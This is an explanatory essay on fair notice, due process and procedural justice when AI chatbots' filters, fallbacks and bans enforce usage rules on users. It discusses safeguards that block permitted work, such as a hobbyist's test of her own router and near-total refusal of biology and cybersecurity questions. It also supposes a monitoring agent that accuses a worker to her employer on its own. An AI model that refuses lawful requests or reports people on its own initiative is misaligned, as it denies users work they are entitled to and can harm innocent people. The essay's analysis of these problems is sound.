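# Fair notice and legitimacy when AI systems enforce rules on individuals

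## What is fair notice, and how do AI systems enforce rules on people?

Fair notice means telling people what a rule forbids, and the penalty for breaking it, early and clearly enough for them to comply. The idea comes from law, where courts ask whether a person could have known that an act would be punished. It now also matters to users of AI systems, because the companies that run chatbots set rules for millions of people and leave much of the daily enforcement to software. That software may refuse a request, send it to a weaker model or flag an account for review, often without a human checking first.

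In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman who studies computer security as a hobby reads that the login page of her old home router has a flaw. She asks a chatbot to write a short program that tests whether a stranger could get in without the password. She plans to run it on her own router and then install a fix. A misuse filter classifies the request as hacking.

The hobbyist has followed the published rule, the text users can read, but broken the enforced rule, the line the system in fact applies. The ban on hacking in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses the company's chatbot Claude, covers exploiting weaknesses "without authorization of the system owner" and leaves people free to do lawful security testing on systems they own. Anthropic's filters have blocked more than the policy bans. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a July 2026 help page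 that Anthropic has since replaced, listed vulnerability exploitation among the "dual use" activities, those with both honest and harmful purposes. The filters blocked these activities by default unless the user had obtained an exemption.

She can apply for an exemption through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, but only if she is on a paid plan. She would need to provide a government photo ID and, if asked, a live selfie, and the company aims to answer within two days. Individuals qualify only for the lowest tier, which includes checking whether a vulnerability is real. Exploit development belongs to a higher tier for organisations, and her small program could plausibly count as either. Anthropic cautions that approved users may still run into blocks on work their tier allows.

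SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers who said a policy filter had blocked their harmless requests. These complaints show that such blocks happen, but not how often.

### Four kinds of action

An AI system can act against the hobbyist in four ways. It can refuse a particular request. It can restrict her use of the service, giving her less than she would otherwise get, for one reply or for weeks. It can flag her conduct as suspect to someone inside or outside the company who may act on it. It can penalise her for a supposed breach, such as by suspending or closing her account.

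The chatbot's own model does most of the refusing. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes how the company trained one of its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and then added automated monitors as a separate layer. Because the model refuses in conversation, it can ask the hobbyist whose router this is, but it has no way to check her answer.

The separate layer usually consists of classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for a safeguarded task, or when the model produces harmful output. On Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which are among Anthropic's most capable models, classifiers check every request. One resulting restriction is that a request for offensive hacking techniques may "fall back" to the less capable Opus 4.8, which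 then answers in Fable's place, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a web page about router flaws could trigger one even if the hobbyist's own question was harmless.

Users can find it hard to tell a system-level block from a refusal by the model. On a troubleshooting page for its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI distinguishes system-level messages, which block, slow or reroute a request, from refusals, in which the model replies but declines to help. Software developers get less information. In an example from Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a blocked request returns the label "refusal", the category "cyber" and the name of another model to try.

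Account-level systems use a longer record. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", a more sensitive setting that the company may temporarily apply to people who repeatedly break its rules and remove after a period with few or no violations. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes how customers using specialised models sold to developers temporarily lose access if their suspicious activity passes set thresholds. They can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges there that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. If an app's developer has not given each end user a separate identifier, the whole organisation can lose access, so the hobbyist could be locked out because of a stranger's requests.

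Account-level systems also carry out penalties, often with people involved. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes automated tools that flag accounts and conversations, and trained reviewers who read each flagged case in context. When OpenAI finds an offence that merits a ban, it aims to cut off access immediately. It notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

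Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* records that in the second half of 2025 the company banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Only about 3% of appeals succeeded, but this does not measure how many bans were mistaken, because there was roughly one appeal for every 28 bans and nobody knows whether the people who didn't appeal would have succeeded.

An agent with tools can do more than any of these. It is a model that can send email, open files or operate other software, so it can act on a suspicion without waiting for anyone. Suppose the hobbyist tests her router from a work laptop, and an AI agent that monitors the company's machines writes to the security office and accuses her of hacking. This is agentic enforcement, in which the AI system itself accuses, reports or penalises someone instead of only advising a human. When Anthropic's customers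 use Claude to recommend disciplining a worker, finding a student guilty of misconduct or stopping someone's benefits, Anthropic requires them to have a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation review it before anyone acts on it. They must also make sure the individual knows that AI played a part. This requirement covers decisions, so it applies less clearly to an accusation sent to someone who will decide later.

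### Five kinds of message

"Notice" can mean several things, and a company may provide one and withhold the rest. The wording below is invented for the hobbyist's case.

| Message | What it might say to the hobbyist | When it would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | "Do not exploit weaknesses in a system without its owner's permission. You may test systems you own." | Before she starts using the service |
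| Specific warning | "Your request for a login-bypass program appears to break our hacking rule. If you send more like it, we will suspend your account for seven days." | After the first suspect request and before any penalty |
| Notice that a restriction is in force | "A less capable model answered this message." | When the restriction begins, and for as long as it lasts |
| Statement of reasons | "We switched models because a filter classed your request as building an exploit, which we block by default." | With the restriction or penalty, or soon after |
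| How to appeal | "If the router is yours, tell us here and a person will look again." | With the restriction or penalty, while a reversal can still help her |

Only the first two can reach her early enough to change what she does before a penalty. A specific warning names the conduct, the rule and the penalty that will follow if the conduct continues. The warning is of little use without a chance to change, meaning a period in which she can correct the conduct and avoid the penalty. OpenAI offers such a period for some policy violations but not all.

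A warning puts the hobbyist in an awkward position, though, because the published rule permits what she is doing and she can comply with the warning only by giving up lawful work. A chance to change is most useful to people who are breaking the rule, including those who never understood it. Someone the filter has wrongly flagged benefits more from a statement of reasons, which shows her how the system classified her activity, and from an appeal, which lets her correct the mistake.

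Under the Fable safeguards, users learn that a restriction is in force but learn little about the reason for it. After a fallback to a weaker model, the user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that answered. If the weaker model had answered under the stronger one's name, she would have been under a hidden restriction and might have blamed her own question for the poor answer. The developer's one-word category, "cyber", is a minimal statement of reasons. It identifies the topic but not the words that caused the block or the rule they broke.

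A restriction does not always mean that the user is accused of breaking a rule. Anthropic tells users that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". This would reassure the hobbyist, but she might not find it, because it appears in the general rules and not at the point where she is blocked.

People need to know how to appeal as well as that they can. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. If a notice omitted this detail, some people would not be able to work out how to appeal.

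### Perceived and normative legitimacy

The complaint that an AI system had no right to treat someone a certain way can mean two different things. One concerns perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that an authority has a right to their obedience. Researchers can study this with surveys and experiments because it is a fact about what people think.

Normative legitimacy is an authority's actual right to enforce its rules, whatever people believe. People can argue for or against that right on grounds such as whether a company applies the rules it published and corrects its mistakes.

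The hobbyist could accept a polite, well-explained block even if the company had no good reason for it, and she could resent a justified block that came as a bare error code. Much of her reaction depends on procedural justice, which is the fairness of how someone makes and communicates a decision, as distinct from its outcome. Evidence that fair procedures make people more willing to obey is evidence about perceived legitimacy, not about whether people ought to obey.

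### How often is a flag right?

A filter can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users break the hacking rule, and that its filter catches 99% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The filter flags 990 violators and 9,990 other users, so only about 9% of the 10,980 people flagged broke the rule.

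In general, if *b* is the share of users who break the rule, *c* the share of violators whom the filter catches and *w* the share of lawful users whom it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

Catching more violators barely raises the share of flags that are correct, which is still about 9% even when *c* is 100%. Reducing wrongful flags raises it much more, to about half when *w* is 0.1%. Human review also helps by removing wrongful flags. If reviewers threw out 95% of the false flags in the original example and upheld 95% of the correct ones, about 940 violators and 500 lawful users would remain flagged, so a little over a third of any resulting penalties would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

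An average of 1% also doesn't show who bears the errors. If 9,990 of the lawful users did security work, a filter that flagged all of them and no other lawful users would have the same error rate. Early tests of Claude Fable 5 suggest that blocks cluster by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, while another tester, Vals AI, found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are not error rates, because test questions differ from everyday use and Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch. By August 2026, Anthropic had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Even so, someone like the hobbyist learns more from the figure for her own subject than from the average.

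Whether the flag on her request counts as an error depends on which rule it is judged by. The kind of false positive that matters to her is a flag or penalty on someone who did not break the published rule. Anthropic uses the term for a classifier that flags content outside its intended scope, and in biology that scope deliberately includes dual-use research. By that definition, a hacking filter designed to block all exploit-building works correctly when it stops her. A company could therefore report a very low error rate that leaves her out, because it measures errors against the rule it enforces rather than the one it published.

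How much a wrong flag harms her depends on what follows it. She may lose a good answer and a few minutes to a fallback, a week's work to a suspension, and possibly her job to an accusation sent to her employer. Warning people in advance can also do harm, because the warning reaches the 990 violators too and may give some of them time to hide what they are doing. Whoever enforces the rules therefore has to decide which of the five messages each of the four actions calls for, and whether the person should receive it before or after the action.

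## What does the law require by way of fair notice, and why?

In the United States, the law of fair notice rests mainly on two clauses of the Constitution. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. Courts have read two duties into those words. A government must write its rules clearly enough for people to follow them. It must also usually tell a person what it plans to do, and listen to her answer, before it takes something from her. An agency can meet one duty without meeting the other. For example, a city with a clear parking rule may still tow the wrong car without first hearing from its owner.

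### Rules that people can follow

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the clarity requirement its classic form in *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), a dispute over wages. An Oklahoma law required builders on state contracts to pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. Each day's breach was a separate offence, punishable by a fine or three to six months in prison. When a bridge-building company paid some labourers $3.20 a day, the state's labour commissioner surveyed nearby employers, found daily wages from $3.00 to $4.05, and declared the current rate to be $3.60. The Court held the law void because a criminal statute denies due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning" and would differ about how it applies. Oklahoma had no single current rate, and people would probably disagree about where a bridge's locality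 ended.

The company had already received something close to a specific warning, since the commissioner had named the shortfall and threatened to act. The law was still invalid, because a builder learns from such a warning only what one official wants, and the next official might choose a different figure, such as $3.80.

In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Court explained that vague laws can trap innocent people who had no fair warning. Such laws also leave policy to police officers, judges and juries, who may then decide case by case and favour some people over others. When a vague law touches on speech, people who are unsure where the boundary lies avoid saying things they have every right to say.

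The Court accepted some imprecision in the same case. Police had arrested 40 of about 200 people demonstrating beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after warning the group. A jury convicted Richard Grayned under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The justices called the question close but upheld the ordinance because they expected the Illinois courts to apply it only to actual or imminent disruption, which people can judge by its effect on normal school activities. Chief Justice Warren had similarly written in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) that a few doubtful cases at the edge do not void a law that plainly covers a general class of offences.

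Vague wording is harder to defend when judges must apply it to an imaginary case. A federal statute raised the sentence for illegal gun possession from at most 10 years to at least 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. Its definition of violent felony included any crime whose conduct "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply this clause, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate its danger. The Court tried four times to interpret the clause before striking it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), and Justice Scalia treated those failures as evidence of vagueness. The lower courts disagreed about what question to ask, and not just about close cases, which even a clear law produces. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), Justice Kagan applied the same reasoning to a definition in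 immigration law, so the doctrine extends beyond criminal trials.

A filter that blocks all exploit-building works a little like the clause in *Johnson*. It blocks the hobbyist's request because of what such requests might lead to in general, regardless of whose router she means to test.

### Rules that people had no reason to look for

A person can break a clear rule without knowing it exists. Los Angeles made it a crime for anyone with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. Lambert, who had lived there for over seven years and had a forgery conviction, offered to prove that she had never heard of this duty. The trial court refused the evidence, and after a jury found her guilty, it fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

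In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed Lambert's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Douglas stressed that she had done nothing except remain in the city, and that nothing in her situation would have prompted her to ask about registration. When she learned of the duty to register, she had no opportunity to comply and avoid the penalty.

Justice Frankfurter objected in dissent that American law was full of offences people could commit without knowing it, and that the difference between acting and failing to act did not matter enough to decide the case. He predicted that *Lambert* would remain an isolated decision, and later courts have largely proved him right by confining it to passive conduct. Ignorance of the law is ordinarily still no excuse, provided the state has published the law in a form people can find and understand. *Lambert* would do little to help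 the hobbyist, because she sent a request, and anyone sending requests to a chatbot can be expected to know that it has rules.

She would have a stronger argument under the cases on regulators. In *General Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1995), General Electric had distilled and recycled a solvent contaminated with PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical transformers, before incinerating it. The Environmental Protection Agency read its regulations as requiring immediate incineration of the whole mixture, and fined the company $25,000. The D.C. Circuit accepted that reading as permissible but set aside the fine because, as Judge Tatel wrote for the court, the regulations had not given the company fair warning of it. The test was whether a company acting in good faith could have worked out what the agency expected from the regulations and the agency's other public statements.

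The Supreme Court took a similar view in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, announced in 2004 that even a single swearword could count as indecent. It then applied its new approach to awards shows Fox had already broadcast and to a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of an ABC police drama. The justices set aside the findings against both networks. The agency could still adopt a stricter policy for the future, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could insist on its own reading once it had told people about it.

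### Notice before a penalty

The second duty is to give notice in the individual case. In *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), a New York bank that managed a pool of small trusts asked a court to approve its accounts, which would end the beneficiaries' right to complain about past mismanagement. State law required only a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court found this good enough for beneficiaries whom nobody could trace, but not for those whose addresses the bank had on file. The bank had to use a method that someone who really wanted to inform them might choose. An online service can always reach an account holder when she logs in, so by this standard a change to a general policy page would not be adequate notice that her account is about to be suspended.

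New York City had been stopping people's welfare payments and holding full hearings only afterwards. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required notice of the reasons and a hearing first, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the justices declined to extend that rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received a letter with the reasons for a tentative decision to stop his payments and a chance to reply in writing, but could have a hearing only after they stopped. The Court held that this was enough, and set out three factors for deciding such cases:

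- the private interest that the government's action will affect
- the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's own interest, including the money and effort that additional safeguards would cost

Suppose a government agency ran the hobbyist's chatbot and proposed to suspend her account for seven days. Her interest in keeping access would be modest if she used it only for weekend projects, though a professional with a deadline would lose more. Eldridge could recover all his missed payments if he won later, but the hobbyist could not get her week back, which is a reason to hear her before suspending the account.

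The risk of a mistake strongly favours her. In the earlier illustration of a filter backed by human reviewers, about 500 of the 1,440 people still facing a penalty had broken no rule. A message asking whose router this is would let her supply the fact the filter lacks, though how useful the message is depends on whether the agency can check the answers.

The third factor is harder to estimate. Sending a message costs almost nothing, but someone has to read the replies, and some violators will use the extra time to do harm. One way to put the balance is that advance notice is worth giving when

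*kv* > *nr* + *md*,

where *k* is the number of wrongful suspensions it prevents, *v* the cost of each to the user, *n* the number of people notified, *r* the cost of handling each reply, *m* the number of violators, and *d* the average harm each does because of the delay. Say that the agency notifies all 1,440 people at $5 each, and that this clears 300 lawful users who would each have lost $50. It spends $7,200 to save $15,000. With 940 violators in the group, notice is still worthwhile if the delay lets them do less than about $8.30 of harm each on average. That seems plausible for people sending spam. For hacking it may not be, because a single break-in costing $10,000 would wipe out the gain.

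The figures are invented, but they illustrate the likely sources of disagreement about advance notice. Most people on either side could agree that wrongful suspensions are bad and that replies take time to read. They will differ about how much damage the worst violators can do in a day or two and how often the filter finds such people.

*Goss v. Lopez* (1975), on suspending pupils from public schools for up to ten days, suggests what a court might require in a case of this size. The Supreme Court required only that the school tell the pupil what the accusation is, explain the evidence if the pupil denies it, and listen to the pupil's side, normally before the suspension begins. A school could immediately remove a pupil who posed a continuing danger and hold the discussion as soon as practicable afterwards. By the same standard, the agency would have to send the hobbyist a short message and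 give her a chance to reply before she loses access, unless it had grounds to think that waiting was dangerous in her case.

Some lawyers think this calculation leaves out what matters most. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, argued soon after *Mathews* that the three factors measure only whether a procedure gets the right answer at reasonable expense. People may also want a hearing because it is degrading to have an official decide their affairs without speaking to them. If Mashaw is right, the hobbyist has a claim to an explanation even when it would not change the result.

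### Why give notice at all?

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made a related argument long before these cases. In *Truth versus Ashhurst*, written in 1792, he attacked judges for inventing rules as they went along and then punishing people under them. He wrote that they made law the way a man makes laws for his dog, by waiting until the dog does something he dislikes and then beating it. The dog may eventually learn the rule, but only through punishments that a human being could have been spared by being told beforehand. A user who discovers a filter's limits by having a message blocked or, more seriously, an account suspended learns in much the same way.

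In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of King Rex, a well-meaning ruler who fails to make law in eight different ways. Rex keeps his rules secret, then publishes them in language nobody can understand, and finally publishes a clear code that his own judgments ignore. Fuller drew eight requirements from these failures, including publicity, clarity, and congruence, which means that officials must apply the rules as announced. He saw a bargain in which citizens accept the burden of following published rules, and in return the government judges them by those rules and no others. If officials break this bargain, citizens lose much of their reason to follow the rules.

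The basic idea of Joseph Raz's *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977) is that law must be capable of guiding the people subject to it. Raz compared this quality to the sharpness of a knife, which makes it a better knife whether a surgeon or a murderer uses it. Similarly, a clear, well-publicised law can still be wicked. Raz still thought this quality mattered morally, because respecting people's dignity means treating them as able to plan their own futures, and they cannot plan around rules they do not know. Clear notice therefore contributes to an authority's normative legitimacy but is not enough to establish it.

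The argument against arbitrary enforcement is separate from the argument about notice. If a law let police arrest anyone they pleased, everyone would know they could be arrested, but the law would still be intolerable. The vagrancy ordinance in *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972) came fairly close to this. The Supreme Court held it void because it failed to give fair notice, criminalized normally innocent activities and gave the police almost unlimited discretion.

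European human rights law has a similar requirement. The European Convention on Human Rights allows states to limit freedoms such as speech only by measures "prescribed by law". In *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), the European Court of Human Rights held that a rule counts as law only if people can find it and can foresee, to a reasonable degree and with professional advice if necessary, the consequences of their actions. The court also expects more foresight from some people than from others. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), which concerned a supermarket manager selling products that the authorities classed as medicines, it expected people to take special care in assessing the risks of their trade. By that reasoning, a penetration-testing firm should study a chatbot's cybersecurity policy more closely than a hobbyist should.

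### Do the reasons hold for a private company?

The American constitutional rules restrain governments, so none of them binds OpenAI or Anthropic when it suspends a user. A company's size does not change this. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube remained a private forum despite its large audience, so a user could not invoke the constitutional right of free speech against its moderation. Users depend instead on their contracts, which the companies draft, and in some places on statutes.

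Companies, by contrast, can use the doctrine against the state. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, did so in the Ninth Circuit case *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). It challenged a 2022 California law that forbids online businesses to use a child's personal information in ways they have reason to know are "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. The law permits certain other uses only if a business can show a compelling reason that they serve the "best interests of children". Each intentional violation carries a penalty of up to $7,500 per child. In March, the court left in place a preliminary ban on enforcing both restrictions because NetChoice was likely to show that they were too vague.

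California had offered clear examples of harm, such as using a child's data to connect them with an abuser. The judges asked about lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings, and found that the statute gave no guidance on them. The state also pointed out that family courts apply a "best interests" test every day. But a family judge studies one child's circumstances, whereas a business would have to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. Chatbot rules raise the same difficulty, because a standard like "harmful" may be workable for a reviewer who knows the facts of one conversation but very uncertain for a filter that screens millions.

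The California law also gave businesses 90 days after written notice from the attorney general to fix an alleged violation and explain how they would prevent another. A district court blocked the whole law in 2023. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit kept the block on this clause because its wording was tied to another part of the law that probably violated free speech. The Ninth Circuit has yet to decide whether the rest of the law can stand without the clause. NetChoice argued that removing the 90 days would turn a law aimed at compliance into a punitive one. The judges found too little in the record to support that. The argument still has some force as a general point about enforcement, and a user suspended without warning by one of NetChoice's members could make it too.

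The case for guidance applies to companies almost unchanged. A company that publishes rules presumably wants people to follow them, and people cannot follow rules they have no way of learning. The chilling effect also applies. If the hobbyist does not know which security questions might make her lose the account, she may stop asking any, including those that would have helped her fix the router.

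Other reasons for fair notice are weaker for a chatbot company than for a state. A state can imprison people, and they cannot easily move out of its reach, while the hobbyist can switch to another chatbot. A private business may also have preferences that would be improper in a government, such as declining to discuss a subject. Fuller distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a superior gives instructions to get a job done. A manager has to communicate instructions clearly but may depart from them when convenient, and subordinates have no general right to complain. If a chatbot company is only managing its own product, it owes users clear rules but perhaps not congruence between those rules and its actions.

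This description fits some of what the companies do. Choosing which model answers a question looks like managing a product, but closing an account for breaking a rule looks much more like punishment, especially if the user keeps years of work there or if rival services run similar filters. Her claim to be heard should therefore be stronger the more she stands to lose and the harder it is to go elsewhere. Her claim to an accurate statement of the rules does not depend on either, since the company chose to publish them and invited her to rely on them.

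### When the software applies a different rule

All these doctrines assume that somebody knows what the enforced rule is. The Environmental Protection Agency could have told General Electric how the agency interpreted its regulations. A company that uses machine learning to enforce a policy may be unable to tell people what rule its system applies.

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) uses Facebook's hate speech policy to describe the problem, starting from the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, settles in advance what matters, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Over the years, Facebook's written policy moved towards detailed rules, while its enforcement technology moved towards standards. Early filters looked for words on a list, so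 a moderator could name the word that had caused a removal. Later systems learned from examples that people had labelled. Large language models go further, because they can read a post against the policy and weigh its context in ways that nobody has written down.

Keydar and colleagues argue that such a model in effect applies "rules by the millions", a vast number of small learned patterns that combine differently in each case. They gave Google's Gemini a one-sentence definition of hate speech and tested it on a sentence repeating the antisemitic trope that Jews own almost all the American media. Gemini classed the sentence as hate speech when it appeared alone, as not hate speech when it began by attributing the claim to the *New York Times*, and as hate speech again when it cited the political strategist Steve Bannon instead.

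The test was small and did not involve Facebook's own system or full policy. The second and third versions differed only in the name of the source. The definition does not mention the source, so a user could not have learned from the published rule that it would affect the verdict. Both versions report the claim, so the distinction between reporting a claim and making it does not justify the second verdict.

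A company could train a model to follow its written policy more literally by using many examples that obey the rules. Keydar and colleagues warn that this would sacrifice the sensitivity to context that led companies to adopt these models, such as the ability to recognise when members of a group are reclaiming a slur. A rigid filter would be easier for the hobbyist to predict, but a flexible one might take into account that she said the router was hers.

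In *Disorderly Content* (2022), the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman compares platforms' moderation of sexual material with the policing of gay life in American cities from the 1930s to the 1960s. New York police arrested men for "disorderly conduct" that included walking together or speaking into each other's ears. The laws never mentioned gay people and were vague enough to let officers decide who was disorderly. Waldman finds similar vagueness in the platform rules he examined. TikTok banned "erotic kissing" without explaining what made a kiss erotic, and YouTube warned that its examples of forbidden content were not a complete list. Users who appealed often received a final decision with no explanation.

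The comparison has limits, several of which Waldman acknowledges. Some men convicted of sodomy spent decades in prison, and removing a video does far less harm, even when someone loses their livelihood as a result. Much of the evidence that platforms treat queer users worse consists of individual reports and tests of particular algorithms. The comparison still illustrates that loosely worded rules, whoever enforces them, tend to fall hardest on people the enforcers already distrust. Those people could sometimes challenge the police in court, but they have no equivalent remedy against a platform.

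Courts dealt with vagrancy laws by making legislatures write more precisely. That remedy works less well for machine enforcement, because Facebook had already made its hate speech policy more precise and the model still classified posts by a different standard. Outside scrutiny has also tended to cover only the written rules. In one of the first cases before Meta's Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its moderation decisions, the company argued that it did not matter whether software or a person had removed the post.

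Some of the gap between published and enforced rules is deliberate, and a company can close that part by describing it, as Anthropic did with its list of blocked dual-use work. The company can't publish the part that a model has learned, because no text of it exists, but it can run known cases through the filter and report how often it blocks lawful requests in each subject. That would give the hobbyist a rough idea of her risk. The company can also decide her appeal by the published rule. General Electric escaped its fine, even though the court accepted the agency's reading of the rule, because it could not have known of that reading. On the same principle, a user who followed the published policy should not lose her account for breaking a rule that nobody could have shown her.

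## Do warnings and fair treatment make people obey, outside the internet?

The legal arguments for notice mostly concern what an authority owes people. Supporters of notice often add that people who know the rules and feel fairly treated are more likely to comply. If that is true, a chatbot company has a reason of its own to warn the hobbyist before it suspends her. Researchers have tested the claim on drivers, taxpayers, people with court dates and residents of high-crime streets. Their results are hard to interpret because a warning can frighten people, remind them of something they forgot, or persuade them that the authority deserves their obedience, and many experiments don't separate these effects.

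### Fear of the penalty, or respect for the authority

Deterrence theory, which Bentham and the Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria developed in the eighteenth century, assumes that people weigh what they would gain from breaking a rule against what it might cost them. In its simplest form, someone breaks a rule when

*g* > *pc*,

where *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of a penalty as she sees it, and *c* the cost of the penalty to her. Suppose a user would gain $10 from a forbidden program and thinks she has a 5% chance of losing an account worth $100. Her expected loss is $5, so she goes ahead. If a specific warning persuades her that the company is watching and that the chance is really 20%, her expected loss rises to $20 and she stops. On this theory, the warning works by making the penalty credible, and it would work just as well if it were rude. A company that promised everyone a warning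 would also lose some deterrence, since a user who had not yet received one could break the rule once for free.

The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued for decades that people have a stronger motive to obey than fear of punishment. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, accept that punishment can deter, but say the effect is usually small and depends more on the certainty of the penalty than on its severity. Police rarely have enough officers to watch one place closely for long, so the perceived risk fades. That limit matters less to a chatbot company whose classifiers check every message.

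Tyler's alternative grew out of work by John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, who published *Procedural Justice* in 1975. In one of their experiments, students played a business game that ended with an accusation of spying. In some hearings a lawyer for each side presented its case, and in others a single investigator gathered the evidence for both. Students thought the hearing with lawyers was fairer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let someone else make the decision if they can control what that person hears. They called this kind of control "process control", and later researchers usually call it "voice".

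Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted voice because it helped them get the right result. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found another reason in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). They let some students comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, and others only afterwards, when it was too late to change it. Students who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke too late still rated it fairer than those who never spoke. By analogy, the hobbyist would probably prefer a chance to reply before a suspension, but she might also value an appeal that was unlikely to succeed.

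Tyler turned these findings into a theory of obedience. People judge an authority by whether it lets them tell their side (voice), decides on the facts and without bias (neutrality), treats them with dignity (respect) and seems to mean well (trustworthy motives). People who are treated fairly are more likely to see the authority as legitimate, and so to feel that they ought to obey it. Tracey Meares, a legal scholar who works with Tyler, explained how this differs from deterrence in *Justice That We Can Trust with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet. Someone who obeys only from fear of punishment has not made the rule her own, so she has no reason to follow it when nobody is watching.

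The early evidence came from surveys. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and about half of them again a year later. People who expected to be caught broke fewer laws, but belief in the authorities' legitimacy was a better predictor of whether people obeyed.

A specific warning fits both theories because it explains the rule and also threatens a penalty. Comparing warned people with people who were told nothing therefore cannot show which theory is right, even if the warning works. The explanation and the threat may even work against each other. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, caution that regulating people through threats can weaken their own commitment to the rules.

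### What happened when police tried to be fairer

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first randomised field trial of the theory, run during roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia. The researchers randomly assigned 60 police operations to either normal practice or a script. In normal practice, officers said little beyond how to blow into the breathalyser and stops lasted 20 seconds on average (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*), which left little room for fairness of any kind. Officers with the script explained the test, told drivers how many people had died on the roads, invited questions and thanked them.

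Drivers who heard the script were 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drinking and driving had changed. They were also more satisfied with the police and reported slightly more compliance during the stop. The gap between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of individual scores (*d*), was 0.18 for satisfaction and 0.07 for compliance. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.07 means that the average driver who heard the script reported more compliance than about 53% of the drivers who did not. If there were no difference, that figure would be 50%.

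Even that small effect is based on self-reports from the roughly 13% of drivers who returned the survey. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later drove drunk. The script also combined fairness with information about deaths, and that information could have changed people's minds about drink-driving without changing their view of the police.

In *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, MacQueen and Bradford (2015) repeated the experiment in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign. They paired 20 road policing units and randomly chose one unit in each pair to try the new approach. Officers had objected to a script, so they received a list of messages to fit into each stop and a leaflet to hand out. Drivers filled in questionnaires before and after the change, so the researchers could compare how answers changed in the two groups of units.

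The messages seem to have made things worse. Drivers' satisfaction with the stop and their ratings of how fairly officers had treated them fell relative to those in the comparison areas. Perceived legitimacy did not change detectably. The evidence for harm is fairly weak, because the falls were statistically significant only at the 10% level and only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires were returned. Still, the results don't support the idea that adding fair-sounding messages to an encounter reliably improves it.

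Scottish officers already explained stops and tried to put drivers at ease, and at least 80% of responses to every question about the encounter were positive, so there was little left to improve. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the extra messages may have lengthened the stops or made officers sound as if they were reading from a list. In a later paper, they reported that poor communication within the force had led officers to misunderstand the experiment. The same messages may therefore help when officers would otherwise say nothing, but do harm when they take the place of a real conversation.

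Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, tested a much stronger treatment. They picked 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and assigned half to officers with 40 hours of training in the four elements and half to officers with a half-day briefing on patrolling such places. Only 28 officers took part. Observers who did not know which group an officer was in rode along on 129 shifts, so the researchers could check whether the training had changed what officers did.

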